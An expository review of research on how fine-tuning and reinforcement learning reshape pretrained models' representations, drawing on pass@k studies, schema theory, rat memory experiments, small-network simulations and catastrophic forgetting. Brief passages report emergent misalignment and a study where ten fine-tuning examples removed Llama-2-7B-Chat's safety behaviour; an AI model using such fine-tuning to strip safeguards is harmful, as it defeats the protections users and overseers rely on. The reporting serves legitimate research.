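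Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argued that whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities depends on what pretraining has left unlearned. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but never raised pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model could reliably solve. The effects of reinforcement learning also carried over to a particular type of story setting when 1 per cent of the pretraining data used that setting, but not when 0.1 per cent or less did.

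Work from 2026 mostly fits this conditional answer, although some of it makes stronger claims. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities "decisive". After training, pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, but the test had 30 problems, so this is a difference of one problem.

By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the average didn't show this because other problems stopped being solvable. Part of that gain could be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times, and could well succeed in another 256 attempts without any training. In a second experiment, which avoids this difficulty, reinforcement learning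 on only the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how both sides could be right. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. With 20 independent steps at 60 per cent each, a model succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. A model that gets better at familiar steps can therefore solve a problem that the base model would practically never have solved.

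Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a network to merge steps, not just to do each one better. They pretrained a small network on the single-step rewriting rules of an invented grammar, then rewarded it only for well-formed solutions that ended in the right symbol. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time took more steps than the length limit allowed. On the two hardest groups, the pretrained network solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. For example, from the rules that rewrite "ae" as "c" and "bc" as "a", it learned to rewrite "bae" directly as "a".

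The network already knew the individual steps, so the length limit partly explains why these problems were out of reach. Still, the merged steps were not in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found similar merging on logic circuits in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. Merging appeared reliably only when the pretraining data contained long runs of simplifying steps; the same number of scattered steps did not have this effect.

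New strategies of this kind may not carry over to other problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve string equations by derivation, but on unfamiliar types the model went back to trying out possibilities. A failed training run is weak evidence that an ability is missing. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that produced a target sentence about 0.5 per cent of the time. Rewarding only exact matches failed, but giving partial credit for close matches raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent.

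As of late 2026, the evidence favours a middle position, in which reinforcement learning can assemble new procedures from parts the model learned in pretraining. Pass@k cannot show whether those procedures need new features, because it measures only outputs.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a single sparse autoencoder to examine Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at all stages of training. About ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers, and the strengthened ones mainly tracked formatting such as step breaks. Accuracy rose from 5 to 17.5 per cent when answers had to be in the required format, but only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent when format didn't matter. Adding the strengthened features' directions to the original model produced gains at least as large. A longer run did improve the reasoning itself, raising accuracy from 30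 to 41 per cent regardless of format. However, the autoencoder left just over half of the variance in the model's activity unexplained, so it could have missed many features.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features whose link to reasoning was near zero early in training and clear by the end, and interprets them as built from scratch. They could equally be old features that came to respond to reasoning. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues for a global reorganisation, based on how activity moves between recurring states as a model reasons. But a model could change how it moves between states and still use the same features.

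### The base rate

These studies support different starting forecasts for different kinds of data, but not an overall percentage for how often fine-tuning restructures a model's representations. They cover a small number of tasks, many chosen because they were easy to analyse, and mostly models far smaller than the leading ones.

| What the data asks for | Starting forecast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
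| Suppressing or selecting behaviour the model already has | redirection, with the old behaviour quick to return | fairly good, mainly from small models (Jain and colleagues) |
| Improving a task the model already does fairly well | old features kept and strengthened, with some additions | one detailed case (Prakash and colleagues) |
| A task the model does badly but has the parts for | heavy reuse, with real changes in middle and later layers | mixed (Lin; Wang and colleagues; Griffiths and Musolesi) |
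| Reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problem | redirection, largely towards format and reliability | good for behaviour, thin for features (Yue and colleagues; Du and colleagues) |
| Reinforcement learning just beyond current ability | new procedures from old parts, features uncertain | good in controlled settings (Zhang and colleagues; Abdulsalam and colleagues) |
| A distinction the model does not encode | no base rate from these studies | they mostly chose tasks with usable features |

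The forecasts concern how a model comes to produce the new behaviour. Other encodings may still drift, even though the data doesn't require it. Redirection can also have a large effect. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples changes how a model behaves in unrelated conversations, possibly by strengthening features it already had.

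## Whether the data fits what is already known

How well new data fits what a network already knows is a good guide to how quickly the network will learn it and how much that learning will damage old knowledge, but a poorer guide to which layers will change. People also learn new material more easily when it fits what they already know, an effect psychologists have studied for about a century. For a pretrained model, this effect suggests that data that fits should redirect existing features, while data that does not fit should force the model to restructure them. Experiments on rats and small networks support only part of this forecast.

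### Schemas

Psychologists call an organised body of prior knowledge a schema. In the 1920s, the psychologist Jean Piaget described two ways children use schemas to learn. In assimilation, a child interprets something new through an existing schema, for example by calling every furry four-legged animal a dog. In accommodation, the schema changes, as when the child learns that the ones that meow are cats. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett found in 1932 that schemas also distort memory. When European readers retold an indigenous North American story, they often turned a seal hunt into fishing or sailing.

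In *The Schema Spectrum*, Samiei, Precup and Richards combine these ideas with later work into three processes, which depend on how well new information fits what is already known. They also propose a counterpart for each process in language models.

| Process | Fit | What happens | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | high | an existing schema stores the information quickly and accurately | learning from the prompt, with no change to the weights |
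| Assimilation | medium | an existing schema stores it quickly but distorts it | keeping only the parts of a prompt that match earlier training, or inventing details that match |
| Accommodation | low | the schema changes or a new one forms, which takes longer | fine-tuning |

A version of the paper appeared on the website of the publisher Cell Press in 2026, listed as *Schema theory revisited*.

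The comparison with language models rests on earlier studies, not a new experiment. It is also too coarse for forecasting, because it treats all fine-tuning as accommodation. The models that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned to count a different letter mostly kept their old ability, so fine-tuning does not always rebuild existing abilities. It makes more sense to ask which of the three processes happens during fine-tuning.

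Samiei and colleagues also argue that a network can learn information that fits well with what it already knows while barely changing its connections. The evidence from rats and small networks is more complicated, so small weight changes may not always be a sign of good fit.

### One-trial learning in rats

Neuroscientists have long held that new memories depend at first on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and slowly come to depend on the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, instead. *Schemas and Memory Consolidation* (Tse, Langston and colleagues, 2007) tested whether prior knowledge could speed up this shift.

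Rats learned the task in a square arena 1.6 metres across, with six sand wells that each held food of a different flavour. A rat tasted a flavour in a start box and then had to find the well that held more of it. Each session had one trial per flavour, and sessions were two days apart. The rats' choices were reliably better than chance only from the tenth session, and learning all six pairs of flavour and well took about a month.

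The researchers then replaced two of the six pairs with two new flavours, buried in new wells close to the old ones. The rats had one rewarded trial with each new pair. In a test the next day, with no food in the wells, they dug mainly at the correct new well.

A day after that test, the researchers destroyed about 90 per cent of the hippocampus in ten of the rats and gave the other eight a sham operation. After recovery, both groups remembered the original pairs and the two new ones. The sham group learned two further pairs in one trial, but the lesioned rats could not learn them. So the rats still needed the hippocampus to learn a new pair, but within 48 hours they could remember the pair without it. In a separate experiment, removing the hippocampus three hours after the single trial erased the memory of the new pairs, while removing it after 48 hours did not.

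To check whether the experienced rats had simply become better at this kind of task, the researchers moved them to a second arena with new flavours and a new layout. Even those with an intact hippocampus learned the new pairs as slowly as they had learned the first set.

The last experiment tested whether the rats' comfort in the arena could explain the result instead. Nine rats trained in two arenas, each with a fixed set of flavours and wells. In one arena, each flavour stayed in the same well, while in the other, the researchers changed the pairings every two sessions. The rats then had one trial with each of two new pairs in each arena. A day later, they remembered only the new pairs from the arena with stable pairings. The rats therefore needed a consistent structure linking flavours to places, and familiarity with both was not enough.

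The new information fitted what the rats already knew only in a limited sense, because nothing they knew implied that a particular new flavour belonged in a particular place. They only had to attach an unfamiliar flavour to a location close to one they already knew. McClelland (2013) suggests in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems Theory* that this may be among the easiest things to learn.

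Little may have to change in such a case. *One-shot learning of paired association navigation with biologically plausible schemas* (Kumar, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated rat that slowly learns coordinates for its own position. A second network, with fixed random connections inside it, learns to output the food's coordinates when it receives a flavour. A third network subtracts the rat's position from the goal to find the direction of travel. Once the coordinates exist, the simulated rat can learn a new pair in one rewarded trial by changing only the readout of the second network. The slow stage therefore builds a representation, and the fast stage only redirects it. This mechanism is sufficient for one-trial learning in the simulation, but real rats may use another.

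A follow-up study, *Schema dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (Tse, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2011), measured the activity of two genes in the cortex, Arc and Zif268, which become active when connections between neurons change. One group of seven rats repeated the six old pairs, a second learned two new pairs in the familiar arena, and a third met six new pairs in an unfamiliar arena. In the prelimbic region, at the front of the brain, Arc activity was higher in the second group than in the other two. Zif268 activity in the second group was clearly higher than in the third, but not clearly higher than in the first. Alzforum's *Research Brief* also reports higher activity of both genes in two other cortical regions. Drugs that interfered with the prelimbic region could prevent both new learning and the recall of older pairs.

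Two new pairs in a familiar arena had a larger effect on gene activity in the cortex than six in an unfamiliar one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if good fit meant little change, although gene activity is an indirect measure of changes in connections.

### Interference and complementary learning systems

The rats' cortex learned quickly, which was a problem for a theory that had grown out of research on catastrophic forgetting. In McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 experiment, a network forgot addition problems containing a 1, such as 1 + 3, when it was trained on problems containing a 2, such as 2 + 3.

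Although the two sets of problems are arithmetically consistent, they conflict inside the network because 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 share part of their input, and therefore some of the same weights, but need different outputs. Forecasting therefore depends on whether new data fits the mapping the network has learned, which it may not do even when the old and new data are both true.

When the two sets of problems are mixed, each update has to suit both. In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly used this fact to explain why the brain has two memory systems. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly and replays them to the neocortex, mixed with other experiences. The neocortex learns slowly from the mixture, which lets it absorb new information without overwriting its general knowledge. The theory also influenced AI. *Continual task learning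 in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) describes an early deep network that stored past game states and replayed them during training as it learned Atari games.

The cortex can take over a new memory within two days of a single trial, which it should not be able to do if it has to learn slowly to protect old knowledge. McClelland returned to the network from the 1995 paper to find out why. The new item that had caused forgetting in that paper was a penguin, which contradicted what the network knew about birds, and nobody had tried an item that fitted what it knew.

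### The trout, the cardinal and the penguin

The network answers questions about living things. Each item has its own input unit, and a second set of input units stands for the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Given "canary" and "can", the network should switch on the output units for grow, move, fly and sing. The item's input unit feeds a layer of eight representation units. These and the relation units feed 15 hidden units, which feed 36 output units.

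McClelland first trained the network on 32 examples about eight items: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. After 1,000 passes through these examples, it had learned them well and had grouped similar items together. He then added one spare input unit and used it to represent a trout, a cardinal or a penguin in separate runs. Each new item came with two facts, one about what it is and one about what it can do. The trout is a fish that swims, the cardinal is a bird that flies, and the penguin is a bird that swims.

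The network learned the trout and the cardinal quickly, and its answers about the other animals got only slightly worse. Learning the penguin took many more presentations and made those answers much worse. Mixing the new facts with all 32 old ones reduced the damage but slowed learning, even for the trout, because the old examples kept counteracting the network's tendency to treat similar animals as trout.

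McClelland then froze every weight except those from the new item's input unit to the representation layer. This is the opposite of training only a readout, since only the encoding of the new item can change. After 20 presentations of each fact, every output for the trout was closer to the right value than to the wrong one, but this was still not true of the penguin after 100. The network already had a representation that produced the right outputs for a trout, so it only had to connect the new input to it. It had no representation that produced both "bird" and "swim", which the penguin needed.

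A second simulation imitated the gene experiment. The consistent condition contained two new examples, about a trout or a cardinal, and four old ones. The inconsistent condition contained six new examples about three impossible creatures, such as a plant that is also a fish and can sing. The table shows the results after five passes. The error is the average gap between the most relevant output unit and its target, where 0 is perfect.

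| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | 2 | 6 |
| Error before training | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Error after five passes | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Change in weights into the representation layer | large | small |
| Change in weights into the output layer | smaller | larger, but about the same per new example |

### Why the error signal depends on fit

All three new animals started with the same settings, including the learning rate, so the difference must come from the weights the network had already learned. A network with two weights shows how. It has one input x, one hidden unit with activity a·x, and an output y = b·a·x. The weight a belongs to the new item, and b stands for the weights that carry every item's representation to the output. If t is the target and η the learning rate, gradient descent on half the squared error changes the weights by

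Δa = η(t − y)·b·x and Δb = η(t − y)·a·x.

The update to a is proportional to b because the error can reach a only through b. Let x and t both be 1, let η be 0.1 and let a start at 0. If earlier training has set b to 1, the first step raises a by 0.1. If b is 0.01, it raises a by only 0.001. A change in a also has to pass through b to affect the output, so the output moves 10,000 times less than when b is 1.

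| | b starts at 1 | b starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until y reaches 0.9, with b frozen | 22 | about 230,000 |
| Steps until y reaches 0.9, with both weights free | 15 | 66 |
| Change in a after 5 steps, both free | 0.41 | 0.005 |
| Change in a by the time y reaches 0.9, both free | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Change in b by the time y reaches 0.9, both free | 0.23 | 0.94 |

The small b corresponds to a network that has not yet learned anything useful. McClelland also tested this case by training a network with fresh random weights on facts about a canary, a salmon and a sunfish. After five passes, the weights into the representation layer had hardly changed, because the small random weights in later layers passed back only a weak and disordered signal.

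The penguin is difficult for another reason. Suppose the hidden unit's activity, a, is positive for birds and negative for fish. The unit feeds into the output for "is a bird" with a weight of 1 and into the output for "can swim" with a weight of −1. The penguin's target is 1 for both. Starting from a = 0, the first fact raises a by 0.1 and the second then lowers it by 0.11, which leaves it at −0.01. Both error signals are strong, but they nearly cancel. No value of a makes both answers right, so the network has to either change the weight behind "can swim", which also raises that output for the known birds, or give the penguin a feature of its own.

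McClelland measured this cancellation with an efficiency index, which divides the net change in the weights by the sum of the individual changes. In the penguin example, the index is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. For the weights into the representation layer, it was 0.93 in the consistent condition and 0.27 in the inconsistent one.

Missing structure and conflicting structure therefore both slow learning, but when structure is missing, there may be little old knowledge for new learning to damage. If existing structure conflicts with a new item, the network can learn that item only by changing weights that other items use, unless it has room for a new feature.

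### Good fit can mean large changes

Learning about the trout and the cardinal changed the weights into the representation layer far more than learning about the impossible creatures did, just as new pairs in the familiar arena had the largest effect on the rats' cortex. These changes were safe because each item has its own input weights, so changing the trout's weights doesn't affect the network's answers about a canary. Changes to the hidden and output weights can disrupt what the network has learned about other items, because every item shares those weights.

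This seems to contradict the view that well-fitting information needs almost no change to connections, but the two can be partly reconciled. McClelland compared the conditions after equal exposure, when the consistent items were partly learned and the inconsistent ones had barely improved. The two-weight example shows the same pattern early on. After five steps, a has moved about 80 times as far with the large b as with the small one, but by the time both versions have learned the target, both weights have changed more in the version with the small b. Good fit can therefore mean more change per example at the start but less change in total, so fast weight movement in the first steps is not a sign of poor fit.

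The simulations also complicate the forecast that data that fits leads to redirection and data that doesn't fit leads to restructuring. Learning the trout does change the trout's own encoding, which moves to where the fish already are. But the network adds no feature, the old items keep nearly the same encodings and the old readout works for the new item, so other knowledge is affected as little as one would hope from redirection. In the first five passes, the impossible creatures barely affected the weights into the representation layer, and most of the disturbance was in the later weights, which are part of the readout. So data that doesn't fit can damage the readout first, and any restructuring may come later or not at all.

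Learning about the trout so quickly probably has a drawback too. The two facts about the trout are equally true of the salmon and the sunfish, and McClelland gave the network no target for the trout's name, so nothing in the training pushed the network to represent the trout differently from other fish. This resembles assimilation, which is fast but loses detail, and it is the same problem as moving input B on top of C in the toy case at the start.

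### Scoring fit before training

A forecast is useful only if someone can judge how well the data fits before seeing how the training turns out. The psychological concept of a schema does not provide a score for fit. Gilboa and Marlatte (2017), in *Neurobiology of Schemas and Schema Mediated Memory*, complain that neuroscientists have used the word "schema" rather loosely for many kinds of prior knowledge. *To update or to create?* (Sekeres, Schomaker and colleagues, 2024) defines a schema by three components, one of which is faster processing of new information. Under that definition, the claim that people learn information faster when it fits a schema is partly circular.

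A model's error on the new data before training shows how much it has left to learn, but little about whether its existing features will help. Initial error is therefore an obvious candidate for a score that can fail. In McClelland's second simulation, the initial error was 0.81 for the consistent items and 0.86 for the inconsistent ones, and he attributes much of that small gap to the outputs he happened to test. The network had never seen the trout or the plant that is also a fish, so before training it activated "fish" to about 0.25 for both.

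Some networks do respond more strongly to familiar kinds of input. McClelland built one with 25 input units in a square grid and five representation units that compete to respond. It learned five patterns, each a full row of the grid, for 100 passes, and then switched to columns. The winning unit responded more strongly the better the input matched its weights, and stronger responses produced larger weight changes. The columns produced weak responses at first, so the network changed slowly and went on recognising rows for some time. The strength of the response therefore measures fit without labels or further training. However, standard language models have no such built-in mechanism for slowing learning, and the measure covers only the input. A penguin could score as a familiar kind of bird even though the correct answers about it differ from those for other birds.

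The frozen-weight experiment comes closer to testing what matters, because it tests whether any change to the new item's encoding would be enough. A similar test on a language model would freeze all its weights and train only the embedding of one new word, on sentences that use the word. If this reached a low error, the rest of the model could already handle the new information. The test requires some training, but it takes little compute and leaves the model's existing weights unchanged. None of the work on schemas has used it to predict what full fine-tuning will do.

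*How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a theory in which a single formula combines four geometric properties of neural activity to determine how well knowledge transfers to new tasks. The researchers tested it on artificial networks and on recordings from rats and monkeys. Successful transfer would be evidence that a model's existing features are enough for the new task. But it does not guarantee that ordinary fine-tuning will leave those features unchanged, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found with image models.

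### From eight items to a language model

The main reason to expect McClelland's results to apply to language models is that his model also learns by backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the weights. McClelland considers this a weakness because it is unclear whether the brain does anything similar, and Kumar, Tan and colleagues criticise earlier models of the rat experiments on the same grounds. But it makes the model more useful for predicting how artificial networks behave. The factor b in the update to a follows from the chain rule and would appear in a network of any size.

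But the effect may be smaller in practice. Developers usually train language models with Adam, a form of gradient descent that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. In an idealised version, every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by 0.1 per step, and only the direction depends on the error. In the two-weight example, the output then reaches 0.9 after 6 steps if b starts at 1 and after 10 steps if it starts at 0.01, compared with 15 and 66 under plain gradient descent. Weak signals therefore slow learning much less, but conflicting examples still push a weight in opposite directions and cancel out. If this carries over to full-sized models, a conflict with existing knowledge should slow learning more reliably than a lack of relevant knowledge. McClelland's simulations cannot confirm this because they used plain gradient descent.

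A bigger difference is in the inputs. In McClelland's network, the trout has its own input unit, so large changes to that unit's weights don't affect other items. A language model's input about a trout is ordinary words, which it processes with weights it also uses for everything else. McClelland acknowledges the problem and notes that, without separate units, a new item's input pattern would have to overlap very little with those of known items to avoid interference. He suggests that this may be true of smells in a rat's brain. It is rarely true of sentences, so even consistent data could cause some interference in a language model.

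The consistent items were also unusually easy, since the network already knew all the trained properties of the trout from the salmon and the sunfish. Most new data falls somewhere between a near-copy of something familiar and a contradiction of it. McClelland imagines a learner who knows that members of set A always go with members of set B, and members of C with members of D, and who then meets a new pairing of a member of A with a member of B. The pairing follows the pattern but repeats no known case, and he leaves open whether the cortex could learn it quickly. Fine-tuning data is often like this, for example when it applies a known style of answer to new questions.

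People and networks can respond to the same training schedule in opposite ways. Flesch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned two rules for judging pictures of trees, one for each of two gardens. Those who practised one rule for hundreds of trials before starting the other did better on a final mixed test than those who switched between them throughout. Standard networks do well when they switch between the rules, but forget the first rule when they learn one after the other. This may be because people keep the two tasks in separate patterns of brain activity. Evidence that humans or rats can absorb some material without interference therefore does not show that a network could.

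Given these differences, conflict is the most transferable part of the idea, provided it is checked example by example. A dataset about birds could be 95 per cent cardinals and 5 per cent penguins. Its average fit would look excellent, but the penguins would cause most of the changes to shared weights. It is therefore worth searching a dataset before training for inputs that resemble familiar ones but require different answers. The new task's overall similarity to older ones is a separate predictor, and its predictions do not always agree with those based on conflict.

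## How similar the new task is to the old ones

In several experiments on small networks and image classifiers, networks forgot an old task most when the new one was moderately similar to it, and less when the two were unrelated or almost identical. These experiments come from continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks in sequence. They help with forecasting because task similarity affects whether a network adds a feature, reuses an old one or turns an old one partway towards the new task. The evidence for language models is weaker, partly because a model can fail at an old task while still encoding the information needed for it.

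### Where forgetting happens

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers to distinguish aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then to distinguish dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The two tasks shared all layers except the final readout. During the second task, CKA similarity to the network from before that task stayed high in the layers near the input and fell in those near the output.

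Two further tests also pointed to the higher layers as the main source of forgetting. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected how well the network learned it. After the second task, resetting the highest layers to their earlier weights restored much of the lost accuracy on the first, while resetting the lowest layers restored much less. So the lower layers still produced an encoding that the old upper layers could use. Most of this forgetting counts as redirection if representations are measured halfway up the network, but as restructuring if they are measured near the output.

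### Why moderate similarity can be worst

The same researchers ran two experiments on similarity whose results seemed to contradict each other. In one, networks that had first learned to tell two objects apart, such as a ship and a truck, forgot less when the second task also involved objects than when it involved animals. In the other, networks first learned two animals and two objects together, and a second task about objects made them forget the old object categories more than the animal ones.

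Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the difference to what the network learned from the first task. Training only on objects doesn't push a network to encode animals differently, so even an animal task is moderately similar in its representations. A network trained on both objects and animals encodes them far enough apart that one can change without much effect on the other. Similarity therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

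They support this with a simplified model in which the features stay fixed and only a linear readout learns. One training step on a new input x′ changes the output for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η · (g(x)·g(x′)) · e(x′),

where g(x) is the list of features for x, η is the learning rate and e(x′) is the slope of the loss at the new example (for squared error, the output minus the target). If the two feature lists are at right angles, their product is zero and the old output stays the same. If the two tasks are identical, e(x′) is already close to zero, so again little changes.

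A small example shows what happens at intermediate similarity. Suppose the old input has features (1, 0) and the readout weights are also (1, 0), which gives the correct output of 1. The new input's features also have length 1, and c is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. Let the new target be 2c − 1, so that it rises with similarity from −1 at c = 0 to 1 at c = 1. Training the readout until the new answer is right then changes the old output by c(c − 1), which is 0 at c = 0, −0.25 at c = 0.5 and 0 at c = 1.

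If the new target stays at −1 however similar the inputs are, the change is −c(1 + c), which gives 0, −0.75 and −2. The damage then keeps growing with input similarity, as it would for McClelland's penguin, which looked like a familiar bird but needed different answers. Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity only if the answers become more alike as the inputs do.

Ramasesh and colleagues tested the first case by blending the images and labels of the old task into those of the new one, and forgetting was indeed greatest for intermediate blends. In another experiment, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, a network learned six categories and was then trained on data that changed the animals in two of them, for example by replacing hamsters and mice with shrews and squirrels. Among the four unchanged categories, forgetting was greatest for large carnivores and smaller for categories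 such as electrical devices and vehicles.

### Reusing a unit or activating a spare one

A model with fixed features can't show restructuring. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) analysed small networks whose features change during training. A fixed network, the teacher, supplies the correct answers for random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Changing the teacher changes the task. In the simplest version, each of the two teachers has one hidden unit and the student has two, enough to learn both tasks perfectly. The student gets a new readout for the second task and keeps the old one, unchanged, for testing on the first.

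The similarity of the two tasks is

V = (w₁·w₂) / D,

where w₁ and w₂ are the input weights of the two teachers' hidden units and D is the number of inputs. The weights are scaled so that V is the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 0 means a right angle, 0.5 means 60 degrees and 1 means identical features. Forgetting is the student's error on the first task some time after the switch, minus its error at the switch. It was greatest at intermediate values of V.

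The sequel, *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* by Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), tracks each of the student's two units separately. By the end of the first task, one unit has aligned with the first teacher and the other is almost inactive. How the units change during the second task depends on how much the two teachers overlap.

| Overlap V | Unit used for the first task | Spare unit | Loss on the first task |
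|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | moves slightly, then returns | becomes active and learns the second teacher | small |
| 0.5 | turns partway towards the second teacher | becomes active to make up the difference | large |
| 1 | moves at first, then returns | stays mostly inactive | small, after an early rise |

At an overlap of 0, the student adds a feature and keeps the old one. At 1, it keeps the old feature and only has to learn a new readout, which is redirection. At 0.5, it rearranges the old feature, even though the spare unit could have learned the second task by itself.

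Lee and colleagues attribute this to two opposing trends. As the tasks become more similar, the used unit moves faster after the switch, but it would do less harm if the second task took over that unit completely. A takeover would be harmful at an overlap of 0 but hardly happens there, while at 1 it happens but does almost no harm. In the middle, it is both fairly likely and fairly harmful.

A network trained on pictures of clothing showed a similar pattern. Switching off one unit at a time showed which units each task relied on, and the overlap between the two sets generally grew as the tasks became more similar. Forgetting was again worst at intermediate similarity, where mixing in old examples during the second task also helped least.

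In the 2021 study, students whose second task was similar to the first had a head start but often got stuck at a mediocre solution, while students whose tasks were nearly unrelated eventually learned the second task well. Fast early progress therefore doesn't reliably show that the old features will be enough.

Tasks can be similar in their features or in their readouts. Sorting digits into odd and even, and then into small and large, can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features but could use the same readout. The first pair therefore calls for redirection and the second for restructuring, though a single similarity score might be the same for both. In larger simulated networks, Lee and colleagues found that peak forgetting was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical. By the end of training,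 forgetting was lowest when both were identical.

Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity. Doan and colleagues found in 2020 that it increased with similarity in networks whose features hardly changed. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity, and suggests that the effect depends on task complexity.

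### Model size and spare capacity

If networks can avoid forgetting by using spare units, larger models should forget less. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) reports this effect, but only in pretrained models. An image model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 per cent of its accuracy on a first task while learning a second, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a per cent. The larger pretrained models also encoded different categories at angles closer to 90 degrees, which fits the earlier explanation.

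Results from current language models are mixed on whether larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models could lose up to 80 per cent of their pretraining progress, while larger ones kept more. But in *RL's Razor* (2025), fine-tuning models to high accuracy on science questions substantially reduced their performance on other tasks at every size tested. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most capabilities.

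Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with their starting versions, question by question. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and usually somewhat lower in larger models. For models that had already been instruction-trained and then received large amounts of reasoning data, no single factor explained the results.

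Two studies from 2026 suggest that model size is a proxy for other variables. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models with 6 million parameters on different amounts of text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier material. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without losing English, but one trained on 17,000 could improve only by getting worse at English, apparently because it had little capacity left. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

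*A Deafening Silence* (2026) suggests that forgetting depends on the amount of fine-tuning. In the Pythia language models, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of prediction error) at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But the largest models had seen far fewer fine-tuning tokens per parameter, and when they were trained longer, their forgetting proved "deferred rather than absent". A forecast should therefore consider how heavily a model was pretrained and how much new data it will see for its size, because parameter count alone predicts little.

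### Spurious forgetting

All these results depend on what counts as forgetting. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed that performance can collapse while the knowledge behind it survives. They invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on answering questions about the same people, and finally on answering questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, the model's accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

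To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers copied the model at many points in training. They retrained each copy on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 per cent, and those from the end of training still scored 96 per cent. This test was also stricter than the one that showed the collapse, because it required the whole answer to match and not just the first token.

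Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knew to the old questions. The weight changes support this. In the first 150 steps, they lay in nearly the same directions as the changes that had taught the model to answer questions about the original people, which suggests they were undoing that training. Later changes lay in different directions, especially in the lowest layers. The main axis of variation in the features shifted early, then moved back almost to where it had started.

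They also report two cases from ordinary models. In the first, ten examples designed to make Llama-2-7B-Chat absolutely obedient cut its score on a safety test from 100 per cent to 0, and ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99. The rise is weaker evidence that any of the safety training had survived, because a model without safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples. In the second, a model learned eight tasks in sequence, and its accuracy on some tasks fell sharply, occasionally to zero, then rose again as it trained on later ones.

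Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the original people from 11 to 44 per cent. This seems to conflict with the image experiments, where the upper layers were responsible. The discrepancy may be partly because small changes in low layers add up on the way to the output, so they can change the upper layers' activity a lot. But that cannot explain why resetting the upper layers worked so well in image classifiers, so the layers responsible probably differ between kinds of model and task.

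In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) identified a property of the data that produces such a collapse. They split the possible answers to each question, such as the names of cities, into two halves. In pretraining, the people in group A had answers from one half and those in group B had answers from the other. When the new people in fine-tuning had answers from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly. When the new answers came only from B's half, recall of B largely held up, but recall of A collapsed. Recall of A then partly recovered, although the model never saw A again, and later declined slowly.

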